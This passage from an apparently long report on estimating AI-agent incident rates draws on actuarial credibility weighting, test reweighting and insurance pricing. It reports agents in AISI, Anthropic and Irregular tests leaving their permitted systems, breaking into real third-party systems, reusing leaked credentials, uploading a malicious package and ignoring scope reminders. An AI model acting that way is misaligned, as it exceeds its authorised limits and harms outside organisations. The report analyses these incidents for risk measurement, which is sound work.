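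| Internet access | Open in every run, on purpose | Possible in every run, but open only by mistake |
| Task | One hard challenge, on two simulated networks | A large pool of different hacking tests |
| Models | Seven; Mythos 5 made 43 of the 122 runs | Many runs, possibly including much older models |
| Instructions | Named the target networks and some forbidden systems, but set no rules for using the internet | In the incidents, said there was no internet access and set no limits on where to search |
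| Review | Automated scan and expert analysis of all the runs | Automated search of a very large archive |

The definition alone could account for much of the difference. According to OpenAI (2026), the two actions that AISI attributed to its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, included registering accounts with outside providers and making a server reachable from the internet, and no break-in resulted. AISI also reports that the most serious attempts failed. If only one of AISI's ten runs met Anthropic's definition, and internet access was open in only a tenth of Anthropic's runs, the gap would shrink from a factor of 1,900 to about 19, though both fractions are guesses.

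Differences in models and tasks could easily explain the rest. Nine of the ten AISI runs in which an agent went out of bounds involved Mythos 5. Without that model, AISI would have had 1 such run in 79, about a sixth of its overall rate. AISI's challenge was also hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without leaving the permitted systems. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the mistake doesn't explain every case. Anthropic's incidents happened in runs with 10 to 34 hours of active work, and shorter tests in its archive would have given a model less opportunity to go out of bounds.

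AISI's results also suggest a large difference between models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). If the runs were independent and both models were equally likely to take such action, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages that explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub token (which works like a password) that another developer's agent had left in public. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. The ten runs therefore provide less information than ten independent events would, so both the 4–15% interval and the 2% figure imply too much certainty.

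Neither rate applies to the retailer, whose agent has no instructions to attack anything. But if the risk manager had seen only one of the two rates, she could not have known that a similar-sounding test could give a result 1,900 times higher or lower.

### How much weight to give a deployment's own record

Since other deployments can be so different, it is tempting to ignore them and rely only on one's own data. Actuaries have a standard formula for deciding how far to go in that direction. The credibility weight, Z, is the share of an estimate that rests on a deployment's own data, with the rest resting on the average of its reference class:

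estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × class average

Z = n/(n + k), where k = m/v

Here n is the length of the deployment's own record in years, m is the average yearly incident rate in the class, and v is the variance of the true rates across deployments. This k is a length of time and is unrelated to the k that described unequal rates in the survey calculations.

The formula combines two estimates of a deployment's incident rate, each with its own error. A rate based on n years of the deployment's own data is off by chance, and if incidents follow a Poisson distribution, the variance of that error averages m/n. The class average is off because deployments differ from one another, and the variance of that error is v. Weighting each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance gives the deployment's own data a weight of Z = v/(v + m/n), which simplifies to n/(n + k), where k = m/v.

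The table assumes an average of one incident a year and half a year of data from the deployment itself. The mean squared error of the combined estimate is m/(n + k), and the typical error is its square root.

| Standard deviation between deployments | k, in years | Weight on own data | Estimate after no incidents | Estimate after two incidents | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11.1 | 0.04 | 0.96 a year | 1.13 a year | 0.29 |
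| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 a year | 2.0 a year | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.33 a year | 3.0 a year | 1.15 |

The class average counts as much as k years of a company's own data. When deployments are nearly alike, k is 11 years, and a company should hardly change its estimate after a good or bad six months. When they differ a lot, k is three months, and the company's own record soon matters more than the average.

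The more deployments differ, the less the average helps and the more a company has to rely on its own data, even when it has too little. A high weight on that data therefore doesn't mean that the evidence is good. With a standard deviation of 2, the company gives its own record two thirds of the weight, but its estimate still has about four times the error that it would have in a uniform class. To bring the error down to 0.29, it would need more than 11 years of data under one configuration.

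The retailer's pilot is equivalent to a tenth of a year in production. Even if the pilot's conditions had matched production, its record should get a weight of only 0.29 if the standard deviation were 2, and 0.01 if it were 0.3. The risk manager can't look up the right value, because nobody appears to have published how much incident rates vary between agent deployments. Estimating it would take incident counts and run counts from many companies that define an incident the same way.

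Grouping similar deployments can reduce the variance. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers adjust their prices for each system's specifications and safeguards, and use test scores as a substitute for missing claims data. Doing this well would give an insurer narrower classes, each with a smaller variance and therefore a more useful average. But the insurer would need to know how much each specification matters, and the VentureBeat comparison shows how little can be learned about even one of them from a survey of 107 companies. Test scores are also a problematic substitute, because the two rankings of Claude models were unrelated. Narrower classes also contain fewer cases, which makes their averages less certain.

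The formula also assumes that a deployment's incidents are independent. If incidents come in batches of ten, the variance of the chance error in the company's own rate is ten times as large, and so is k. With a standard deviation of 2, the weight on half a year of the company's own data falls from 0.67 to 0.17.

### Faults that many deployments share

Incidents can also cluster across companies that share a supplier. Between late July and mid-September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests involving Irregular. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular later described all four companies' breaches as part of the same issue. Constantin argues that the breaches are mainly evidence about how the developers manage a supplier, and not about what the models can do,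 because they came from one faulty test environment rather than from four developers losing control of their models.

Irregular says an exercise used a fictional company name that turned out to match a real domain, while internet access was open by mistake. Models from several developers then attacked the real site. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

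The number of separate causes is still unclear. Irregular calls the public disclosures "not materially separate incidents" because, it says, the issue came from a single scenario. That explanation fits the case of the matching name. But Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario, and in one of them the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Those scenarios shared a partner and a mistake about internet access, but not a matching name. The Record notes that Irregular gave no total, only words such as "several" and "a handful".

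Similar incidents in the same year can also have unrelated causes. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* separates the Irregular cases from the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw. AISI's incident had a different cause, since AISI had opened internet access on purpose. However, Mythos 5 was involved in both AISI's incident and one of Anthropic's.

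Customers' agents also share components. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one provider's model could affect a large share of all agents. This can have a severe effect on a base rate, as the example of a hypothetical insurer covering 1,000 deployments shows. Each deployment has an expected 0.1 incidents a year, half from its own causes and half from faults at its model provider. Three providers each serve a third of the deployments, and each provider has a 5% chance per year of a fault that causes one incident at every deployment it serves.

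The insurer should expect an average of 100 incidents a year, but it will almost never see a year close to that average. In 86% of years, no provider has a fault, and the insurer sees about 50 incidents. In the other 14%, it sees about 380 or more. After a few quiet years, it would estimate the rate at half its true value, and the estimate would look better supported than it is because 1,000 deployments sounds like a large sample. One year of data from those deployments provides only about as much information about the average rate as a year of data from six deployments with no provider in common.

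When companies share suppliers, a class average can be much less certain than you would expect from the number of companies in it, even if every company counted its incidents perfectly. Shared suppliers matter less to the retailer's expected losses than to the insurer's, since the retailer has only one agent and a provider's fault is one more way for it to fail. But they matter a lot when the risk manager uses other companies' incidents as evidence. She should first count the separate causes, then count how many deployments each one reached, and check whether her own agent uses the component that failed.

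The tests involving Irregular would give a count of one cause, or a few, and at least four developers. The number of developers may be higher. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) reports asking Irregular in August, before Google's case was public, whether the fault had affected any other clients. Irregular declined to answer.

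## What run-to-run variation does to an estimate

An agent can act differently each time it runs the same task, even with the same configuration. Engineers call this run-to-run variation, or non-determinism. For example, the refund agent might refuse a request today and pay it tomorrow. The agent still has an incident rate, but this variation limits how much anyone can learn about that rate from one test or one recorded incident.

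### Why the same input can lead to different actions

One cause of variation between runs is the deliberate randomness in how language models produce text. A model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "approve" has a probability of 97% and "decline" has 3%, about 3 runs in 100 will decline. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always produce the same text.

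Even with random sampling turned off, a language model often gives different outputs for the same input. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step. Doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. When the lab added the same eight numbers in random orders, it got 102 different totals.

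Thinking Machines Lab explains run-to-run variation this way: servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up the sums and therefore how they are rounded. A customer can't see how busy the server is, so the rounding seems random. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first. The lab disputes the common explanation that the processor's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, because it repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time.

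According to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte, the lab's experiment at temperature zero produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* reports that all of them matched for the first 102 tokens. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, every output was identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar fix in SGLang, a program for running language models. In sets of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always produced one.

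A company that runs a model on its own servers can therefore remove this source of variation, though the model usually runs more slowly as a result. But identical outputs also require identical inputs, and an agent's inputs include whatever its tools return. The retailer's order database changes all day, and an agent with a memory starts each run with different notes. In one of Anthropic's hacking tests, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model then looked for it on the public internet. Runs can also affect each other. In the test where four runs reached the same real company, the model found accounts there, with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created.

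Small differences can grow because each step depends on the ones before it. If an agent has a 2% chance of leaving its usual path at each step, it has a 64% chance of leaving it at least once in 50 steps. Most detours are harmless, but some change the rest of the run. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. The model tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this, and it eventually broke into a third party's machine. If it had not made the addressing mistake, it might never have left the exercise.

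### Randomness does not rule out a base rate

Nobody can predict a single throw of a fair die, but its rate of sixes is still one in six. In 600 throws, the number of sixes will be between about 82 and 118 in 95% of cases. Similarly, if the refund agent pays a wrongful refund in one run out of 20,000, it has a well-defined error rate even though nobody can tell which run it will be.

Rabanser and colleagues give a better reason for doubt, arguing that agents currently meet none of the requirements for defining reliability as engineers do. Engineers define it as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. This requires an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of demands on the system, and fixed operating conditions. But an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, it may encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed in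 advance, and its software and users keep changing.

This argument is strong against a single failure rate for AI agents in general, but weaker against a rate for one deployment. The retailer has written down what counts as an incident, and its log records what customers ask for. Its estimate will apply as long as those requests and the agent's configuration stay roughly the same.

Even then, one clean test is weak evidence about a task. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the agent's chance of failing the task is 95% after one clean run and 31% after eight. If the agent mishandles a particular request 5% of the time, it will pass a single test of that request 95% of the time and eight tests in a row 66% of the time. The retailer could keep the configuration fixed, test 500 requests once each and see no failures, even though dozens of those requests sometimes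 go wrong.

### Eight attempts at the same task

Different tasks also have different chances of failure. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with customer-service agents much like the retailer's. In the retail half of the benchmark, an agent handles 115 requests, such as returning one item and exchanging two others, from a customer played by a second language model. Each task has only one correct outcome, so software checks the result by comparing the final database with the correct one. The agents ran at temperature zero and the simulated customer at 1.0, so the customer's wording varied from run to run.

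The best agent used GPT-4o, a model that is now long out of date, and succeeded in 61.2% of attempts. Yao and colleagues also calculated a measure they call pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successful ones. For eight attempts, the average was below 25%.

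The agent looks very inconsistent, but its result would have been much worse if every task had been equally hard. The table compares the result with two extreme cases that have the same average.

| Chance of success on each task | One attempt | All eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 61.2% on every task | 61.2% | 2.0% |
| Measured | 61.2% | Below 25% |
| 100% on some tasks, 0% on the rest | 61.2% | 61.2% |

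In the top row, the chance of eight successes is 0.612⁸, or 2.0%. Yao and colleagues also examined a separate sample with one attempt per task, in which the agent succeeded 65.2% of the time. That rate gives a chance of 3.3%. The agent must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others.

A beta distribution, a standard model for probabilities that vary between 0 and 1, gives a rough idea of how much the tasks differed. Fitting one to 61.2% and 25% gives a U-shaped curve (with parameters of about 0.85 and 0.54), so the tasks' success rates are concentrated near 0 and 1. On this curve, the agent would succeed more than 90% of the time on about 26% of tasks and less than 10% of the time on about 8%. The other two thirds would be in between.

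The U shape is uncertain. If the true figure for eight attempts is below about 22.6%, or the average is 65.2%, the best fit no longer rises at the low end. The evidence that tasks differ is much firmer, because no plausible correction would bring 25% down to 2 or 3%. Some of the difference may come from faulty tasks, which make an agent appear to fail every time. Yao and colleagues attributed 4 of the 40 failures in the separate sample to typing errors or ambiguity in the customer's instructions.

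Failing a task in this benchmark is also much more common than causing an incident. Many of the failures were errors such as an incomplete answer or an exchange for the wrong lamp, so 61.2% can't be converted into an incident rate for the retailer. But wrongful refunds probably cluster in certain kinds of request, as the benchmark failures do.

### More tasks or more repeats

The differences between tasks determine how much weaker repeated runs are as evidence than runs of new tasks. When an agent runs each task K times, the variance of its average success rate is larger than it would be for the same number of independent runs by a factor of

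1 + (K − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0.42 in the U-shaped fit. The table shows three ways to allocate 800 test runs.

| Tasks | Runs of each | 95% margin of error | Equivalent number of independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 3.4 points | 800 |
| 100 | 8 | 6.7 points | 204 |
| 10 | 80 | 20 points | 23 |

To estimate an overall rate, the retailer should therefore spread a fixed number of runs over as many different requests as it can, drawn at random from its log. But one run per request can't show whether the failures come from a few requests that always go wrong or many that occasionally do. The difference matters because the retailer could send a small group of bad requests to staff, but it couldn't do this with failures that might happen on any request. A sensible compromise is to run a wide sample once and then repeat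 part of it.

Repeated runs are also more informative if the wording of the instructions changes. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents reworded versions of their instructions. The success rate with the new wording was between 76% and 96% of the original rate, depending on the model, according to the results published on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

An overall rate also depends on the mix of requests. Suppose the agent pays large wrongful refunds only when someone returns a gift they received, and does so in 1 of every 5,000 such runs. If 1% of the retailer's 600,000 yearly runs are gift returns, it should expect 1.2 incidents a year. If the share rises to 2%, it should expect 2.4, even though the agent behaves as before. A test set without gift returns would produce no incidents, however many times the retailer ran it.

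### How consistent newer agents are

Rabanser and colleagues measured run-to-run variation in newer models. Their study, which first appeared in February 2026, now covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They also attempted 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The other 24 were excluded because other researchers had found errors in them. Each agent ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

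The score for outcome consistency on a task is

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds every time or fails every time scores 1. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. The published figure is the average over all tasks. An earlier version of the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, which Princeton corrected after several readers pointed it out.

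These scores are hard to interpret directly. With only five runs, a task that succeeds half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. Correcting for this gives the chance that two runs of the same task end differently, which is 0.625 × (1 − score). The tracker's scores range from 0.55 to 0.87, which correspond to chances of 28% and 8%.

The most accurate agent succeeded in 80% of its runs and scored 0.85, so two runs of the same task would end differently about 9% of the time, compared with 32% if every task had an 80% chance of success. Failures were therefore still concentrated in particular tasks, as they were for GPT-4o in 2024.

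An agent can be consistent and still perform badly. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeded only 16.7% of the time but scored 0.80 for consistency, higher than ten of the others, mostly because it kept failing the same tasks. Someone choosing an agent needs to consider both its consistency score and its success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether an agent takes the same path each time. One score compares how often each type of action appears in two runs. The other compares the order of the actions. It is calculated by counting the fewest additions, removals and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, checks the policy and pays in one run, but checks the policy before looking up the order in another. The runs use the same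 actions, so they score 1 on the first measure. Matching the sequences takes two replacements out of three actions, so they score 0.33 on the second.

Every agent on the tracker was more consistent in its choice of actions (0.77 to 0.90) than in their order (0.58 to 0.78). The order often makes no difference, but it matters a great deal if an agent sometimes pays a refund before checking it. A test of only the final result would miss this when the refund is correct. Agents' computing use also varied between runs of the same task, typically by about 20–40% of the average. Longer runs contain more actions that could go wrong, so even a count of runs is an imperfect measure of exposure.

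Consistency has improved much less than accuracy. The least accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.72 for overall consistency and the most accurate scores 0.77, although their success rates are 63 points apart. Rabanser and colleagues score reliability by averaging consistency, robustness, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. They found that reliability had risen only slightly over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

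The comparison makes progress in reliability look somewhat slower than it is, because accuracy had more room to rise. Reliability scores on the tracker already range from 0.69 to 0.87. Much of the gain in reliability comes from better-calibrated confidence, which helps an agent decide when to ask for help but doesn't make its actions more repeatable.

The study also uses only two benchmarks and one way of connecting each model to its tools. Its newest Claude model is Opus 4.7, so the results don't cover Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Rabanser and colleagues caution that setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be in use. The most relevant result for the retailer is that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation on τ-bench for every model, although another language model judged the violations. Serious violations were rare in the newest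 models, but five runs of 26 tasks are too few to estimate their rate.

### Rerunning a real incident

Anthropic reran the original models many times from chosen points in its incident transcripts, and also had other models take over partway through. In longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the responses of the systems the agent was attacking.

In one incident, an internal research model had been breaking into other organisations' systems when it recognised the name of a real company, declared it off limits and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from the same point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the reruns. The original run alone is therefore weak evidence that the model would stop once it realised that its target was real.

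Those reruns were short, so the model might have stopped later. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But if a model that continues once is likely to continue again, the attack could go on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

Earlier in the same run, the model had spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a copy. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of reruns of that part. The original transcript therefore contains a common mistake and a rare recovery, but nobody could tell from reading it which was common and which was rare.

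Small changes in context had a large effect. In the incident where Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope.

| Position of the reminder | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the model's next turn | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
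| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects that the model's continued activity has more influence than the instruction, and found the same pattern in two other incidents. The percentages are all multiples of five, so there may have been as few as 20 reruns in each condition. Even then, the 95% intervals for 90% (68–99%) and 40% (19–64%) would not overlap, so the decline is unlikely to be chance. These figures don't cover what happens after ten or a hundred turns.

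This is a problem for anyone who tests an agent only in short conversations. If the retailer puts its refund rules at the start of the instructions and tests the agent with one-line requests, the rules are always recent. After a customer has argued for 40 messages, the rules are much further back. The test could give an accurate failure rate for short conversations that is badly wrong for long ones. The retailer should include long conversations in its tests, and could have the software repeat the rules just before every refund.

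In a rerun, the responses the second model makes up may be unrealistic, and the agent's earlier bad behaviour, which is already in the transcript, may encourage more. The results are also sensitive to edits. When Anthropic inserted even a neutral sentence into the research model's reasoning, the share of reruns in which the model stopped rose from 5.5% to 14%. Anthropic also notes that drawing more samples from the same points in a transcript adds little precision, because the samples are closely related. A thousand reruns of one incident would give a precise estimate for that situation but almost no information about how often it arises.

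A recorded outcome is therefore one draw from a distribution. If the refund agent prepares a wrongful payment of £5,000 and then cancels it, the retailer's log will show no loss. The risk manager can rerun the agent from just before the cancellation, using a copy of the refund system that can't move money. If the agent pays in 18 of 20 reruns, she should treat the event as a warning that a similar request will probably cause a loss, even though she has recorded no incidents.

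## Estimating a rate by testing and simulation

Rerunning a recorded incident shows how one situation tends to end. To estimate a rate, the retailer has to run its agent in many situations and know how often each arises. It can do this before the agent goes live, using a copy of the refund system that can't move money:

1. Copy the configuration that will go into production, including the model version, instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards.
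2. Draw requests at random from the log, so that each kind appears as often as it does in use.
3. Add hazardous requests on purpose, such as attempted fraud, because a random draw will contain very few.
4. Run each request several times.
5. Grade every run against the written definition of an incident.
6. Reweight the results, so that each hazardous kind of request counts only as much as its real frequency.

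Unlike the pilot, this test covers the newer model and has no approver.

### Reweighting the hazardous cases

Suppose the risk manager sorts requests into three kinds and runs 12,000 tests. The numbers are illustrative, and for now we assume each test uses a different request.

| Kind of request | Share of real runs | Test runs | Incidents in the test | Incident rate | Expected incidents in a year |
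|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 6,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Disputed delivery | 1% | 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% | 6 |
| Attempted fraud | 0.1% | 3,000 | 60 | 2% | 12 |

The overall rate is the sum, over the kinds of request, of

share of real runs × (incidents in the test ÷ test runs)

Reweighting gives an estimate of 18 incidents in 600,000 runs. Without it, the 63 incidents in 12,000 tests would give an estimate of 3,150 a year, which is 175 times too high.

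If she had drawn all 12,000 requests at random, only about 12 would have been fraud attempts, and the test would have had a 70% chance of finding no incidents. Adding hazardous cases makes rare failures measurable. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) suggests the same approach for failures too rare to appear in a random sample of conversations.

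The reweighted estimate has two weak points. The first is the share of fraud attempts, which the pilot can't measure. If the share is 0.5% instead of 0.1%, fraud alone causes 60 incidents a year. The second is the row with no incidents. By the rule of three, 6,000 clean runs are consistent with a rate as high as one in 2,000, which would mean 297 incidents a year because nearly all real requests are ordinary. The extra fraud cases don't help rule this out.

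### More scenarios or more repeats

Bounding a rate at 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean independent runs. Writing 30,000 different requests is expensive, so a tester will be tempted to write 300 and run each one 100 times. But requests differ in how likely the agent is to fail on them, so repeats of one request are partly redundant. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.3, the 30,000 runs are worth

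30,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 977 independent runs

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Equivalent independent runs | 95% upper bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 3,000 | 10 | 8,108 | 0.04% |
| 300 | 100 | 977 | 0.3% |

At the retailer's volume, a bound of 0.3% allows up to about 1,840 incidents a year. Running each scenario more times would barely lower the bound. Ten runs of each of the 300 scenarios already give as much information as 811 independent runs, and by this formula more repeats can never raise that above 300 ÷ 0.3, or 1,000.

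The conversion is only approximate for a test with no failures, since it comes from the variance of an average. If the scenarios' failure rates followed a beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound would be lower, at about 0.11%, but still more than ten times the target. The tester also can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because there are none to compare. The tester has to use a value from more common failures and assume that rare ones cluster to the same degree.

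Published tests often repeat the same prompts many times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collects 9,000 responses per model to 90 prompts, then multiplies the failure rate by a deployment's volume to get the expected number of failures. If responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3, those 9,000 would provide about as much information as 290 independent responses. They are good evidence about the 90 prompts, but multiplying by the deployment's volume assumes that the prompts represent what users will ask.

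### Extrapolating from test scale to deployment scale

A test of 1,000 requests is unlikely to include the worst of the 600,000 that customers will send in a year. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) tries to predict how bad that worst request will be. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

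The method starts from the fact that a request can be risky even if the agent handled it correctly when tested. Each request has some probability p of producing the failure, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability. They convert p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and rank the test requests by score. In the upper tail, the logarithm of the share of requests that score above ψ is often close to a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative slope a. They fit this line to the ten highest scores. The worst of n requests should have a score that about one request in n exceeds, so

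log(1/n) = aψ + b, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a

Suppose the retailer measures p for 1,000 requests. One request in 100 has a p above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p above one in 10,000. A line through these two points gives the following forecast.

| Number of requests | Failure probability of the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
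| 600,000 | 5% |

Adding up the probabilities along the line for all 600,000 requests gives about 0.7 incidents a year, though the test would almost certainly have had none.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on attempts to get Claude models to give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the query counts they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

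The figure most relevant to an incident rate is the chance of at least one failure when each query runs once. With 1,000 test queries, forecasts of this chance were off by an average of 1.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 20. If the retailer's forecast of 0.7 incidents a year were wrong by that much, the true rate could be 0.035 or 14. That range is wide, but a test of 1,000 requests with no failures could not by itself rule out rates of up to 1,800 incidents a year.

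These results come from favourable conditions. The "deployment" queries came from the same generator as the test queries and were at most about a thousand times as numerous. For most of the work, Jones and colleagues also calculated the probability of a specific text directly from the model in a single pass. A refund agent's failure depends on a whole sequence of actions, so the retailer would have to estimate p by running each request repeatedly, and 100 runs can't distinguish a p of one in 10,000 from zero. A smaller experiment did use repeated sampling, with 100 to 500 responses per query, and its forecasts of the highest risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. But even 500 responses are too few to measure probabilities as small as the retailer's.

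Later work found the method less reliable on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the chance that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error into random noise, curvature in a line assumed to be straight, and kinds of input that are missing from the test. Missing inputs are the most worrying for the retailer. If a new type of forged receipt appears in one request in 50,000, the agent will receive about 12 a year, but a test of 1,000 requests has only a 2% chance of including one. If the test includes none, the line won't account for the forgeries, however well it is fitted. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its failures are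 easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error by a factor of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but few companies that buy access to a model can retrain it this way.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how much a small tail sample can mislead. With 2,000 prompts, of which 100 were in the tail, adding noise to a model's input seemed to change the shape of its tail by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the change was 0.009. The fit to the smaller sample had passed a standard check. Zhou used a different extreme-value method, but the same problem applies even more to a line fitted through ten points.

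*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each query's risk more efficiently and then forecasts the worst risk among unseen queries. This would reduce the computation the method needs, but it wouldn't add a kind of request that is missing from the test queries.

For the retailer, adding hazardous cases and reweighting them is usually the better choice, because it produces failures that people can inspect. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing severe failures can itself be dangerous, which matters for an agent that might attack real systems but not for one that pays pretend refunds. Extrapolation is most useful for checking whether there are probably more hazardous requests beyond those the team thought of.

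### How insurers might price from tests

Insurers need a rate before they have enough claims to calculate one. Trout and colleagues propose the basic formula

expected loss = severity × probability × usage

They would estimate severity from past incidents and from red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail as badly as possible. They would estimate probability by simulating the deployment under expected conditions. They prefer to measure usage directly, for example by counting calls to the model, because a company's revenue is a poor measure of how much its agents do.

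If the retailer's average incident costs £2,500, the reweighted test gives an expected loss of 18 × £2,500, or £45,000 a year. If ordinary requests also caused the 297 incidents that the test can't rule out, the expected loss would be almost £800,000 a year. An insurer that based its price on the £45,000 figure alone would be treating the test as far more precise than it is.

Trout and colleagues argue that test results are better than industry claims data in two ways. Test results describe one system, whereas claims data would average over systems with very different safeguards, and they describe that system as it is now. Both points are right, and they address the problems of borrowed rates and outdated records. But test results don't record actual losses, as claims data do, so an insurer would still have to find out whether agents that do well in tests later have fewer claims.

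Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing from traces, the step-by-step logs of what an agent did. Their unit is an episode, which combines a customer, a task and a trace. Fixed rules classify each action (for example, as a read, a payment or a deletion) and score it on five features: whether it can be undone, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it occurs, and how clearly the agent caused it. An action that can be undone completely scores zero, whatever its other features. The rules then combine the trace's score with the customer's assets and the contract to give an expected claim:

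L = p × v × (1 − u) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the probability of a claim, v is how far the loss can be attributed to the agent, u is the share the customer retains, S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible and C is the limit. Suppose an episode has a one-in-1,000 chance of a £5,000 wrongful refund that is clearly the agent's fault. With a £1,000 deductible, a £10,000 limit and a 10% retained share, the expected claim is 0.001 × 0.9 × £4,000, or £3.60.

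On 25,000 simulated episodes, the average pricing error was $17,700 when every customer paid the same price for a product, and $569 when the price depended on the trace. This improvement means less than it seems to, because the same kind of rules produced both the prices and the losses, and because the traces recorded what the agent had already done, which an insurer can't know when it sets next year's premium. An expert audit accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, but Xu and colleagues say that this supports the labelling but not the dollar amounts, which they based on public incidents because insurers' claims were not available.

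Xu and colleagues also tested using traces to prevent losses. On 1,000 real traces from coding agents, their policy sent an episode for review only when the expected saving exceeded the cost of reviewing it. This reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72% while reviewing 18.8% of episodes. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same protection but had to review 51.3%. These losses also came from the rules, so the experiment is better evidence for the ranking of the two policies than for the 72% figure.

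The trace score was a modest predictor of failure, ranking a failing coding run above a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined role, fixed permissions and comparable past traces. That would include the refund agent but not a general-purpose assistant.

### Why a test may not resemble use

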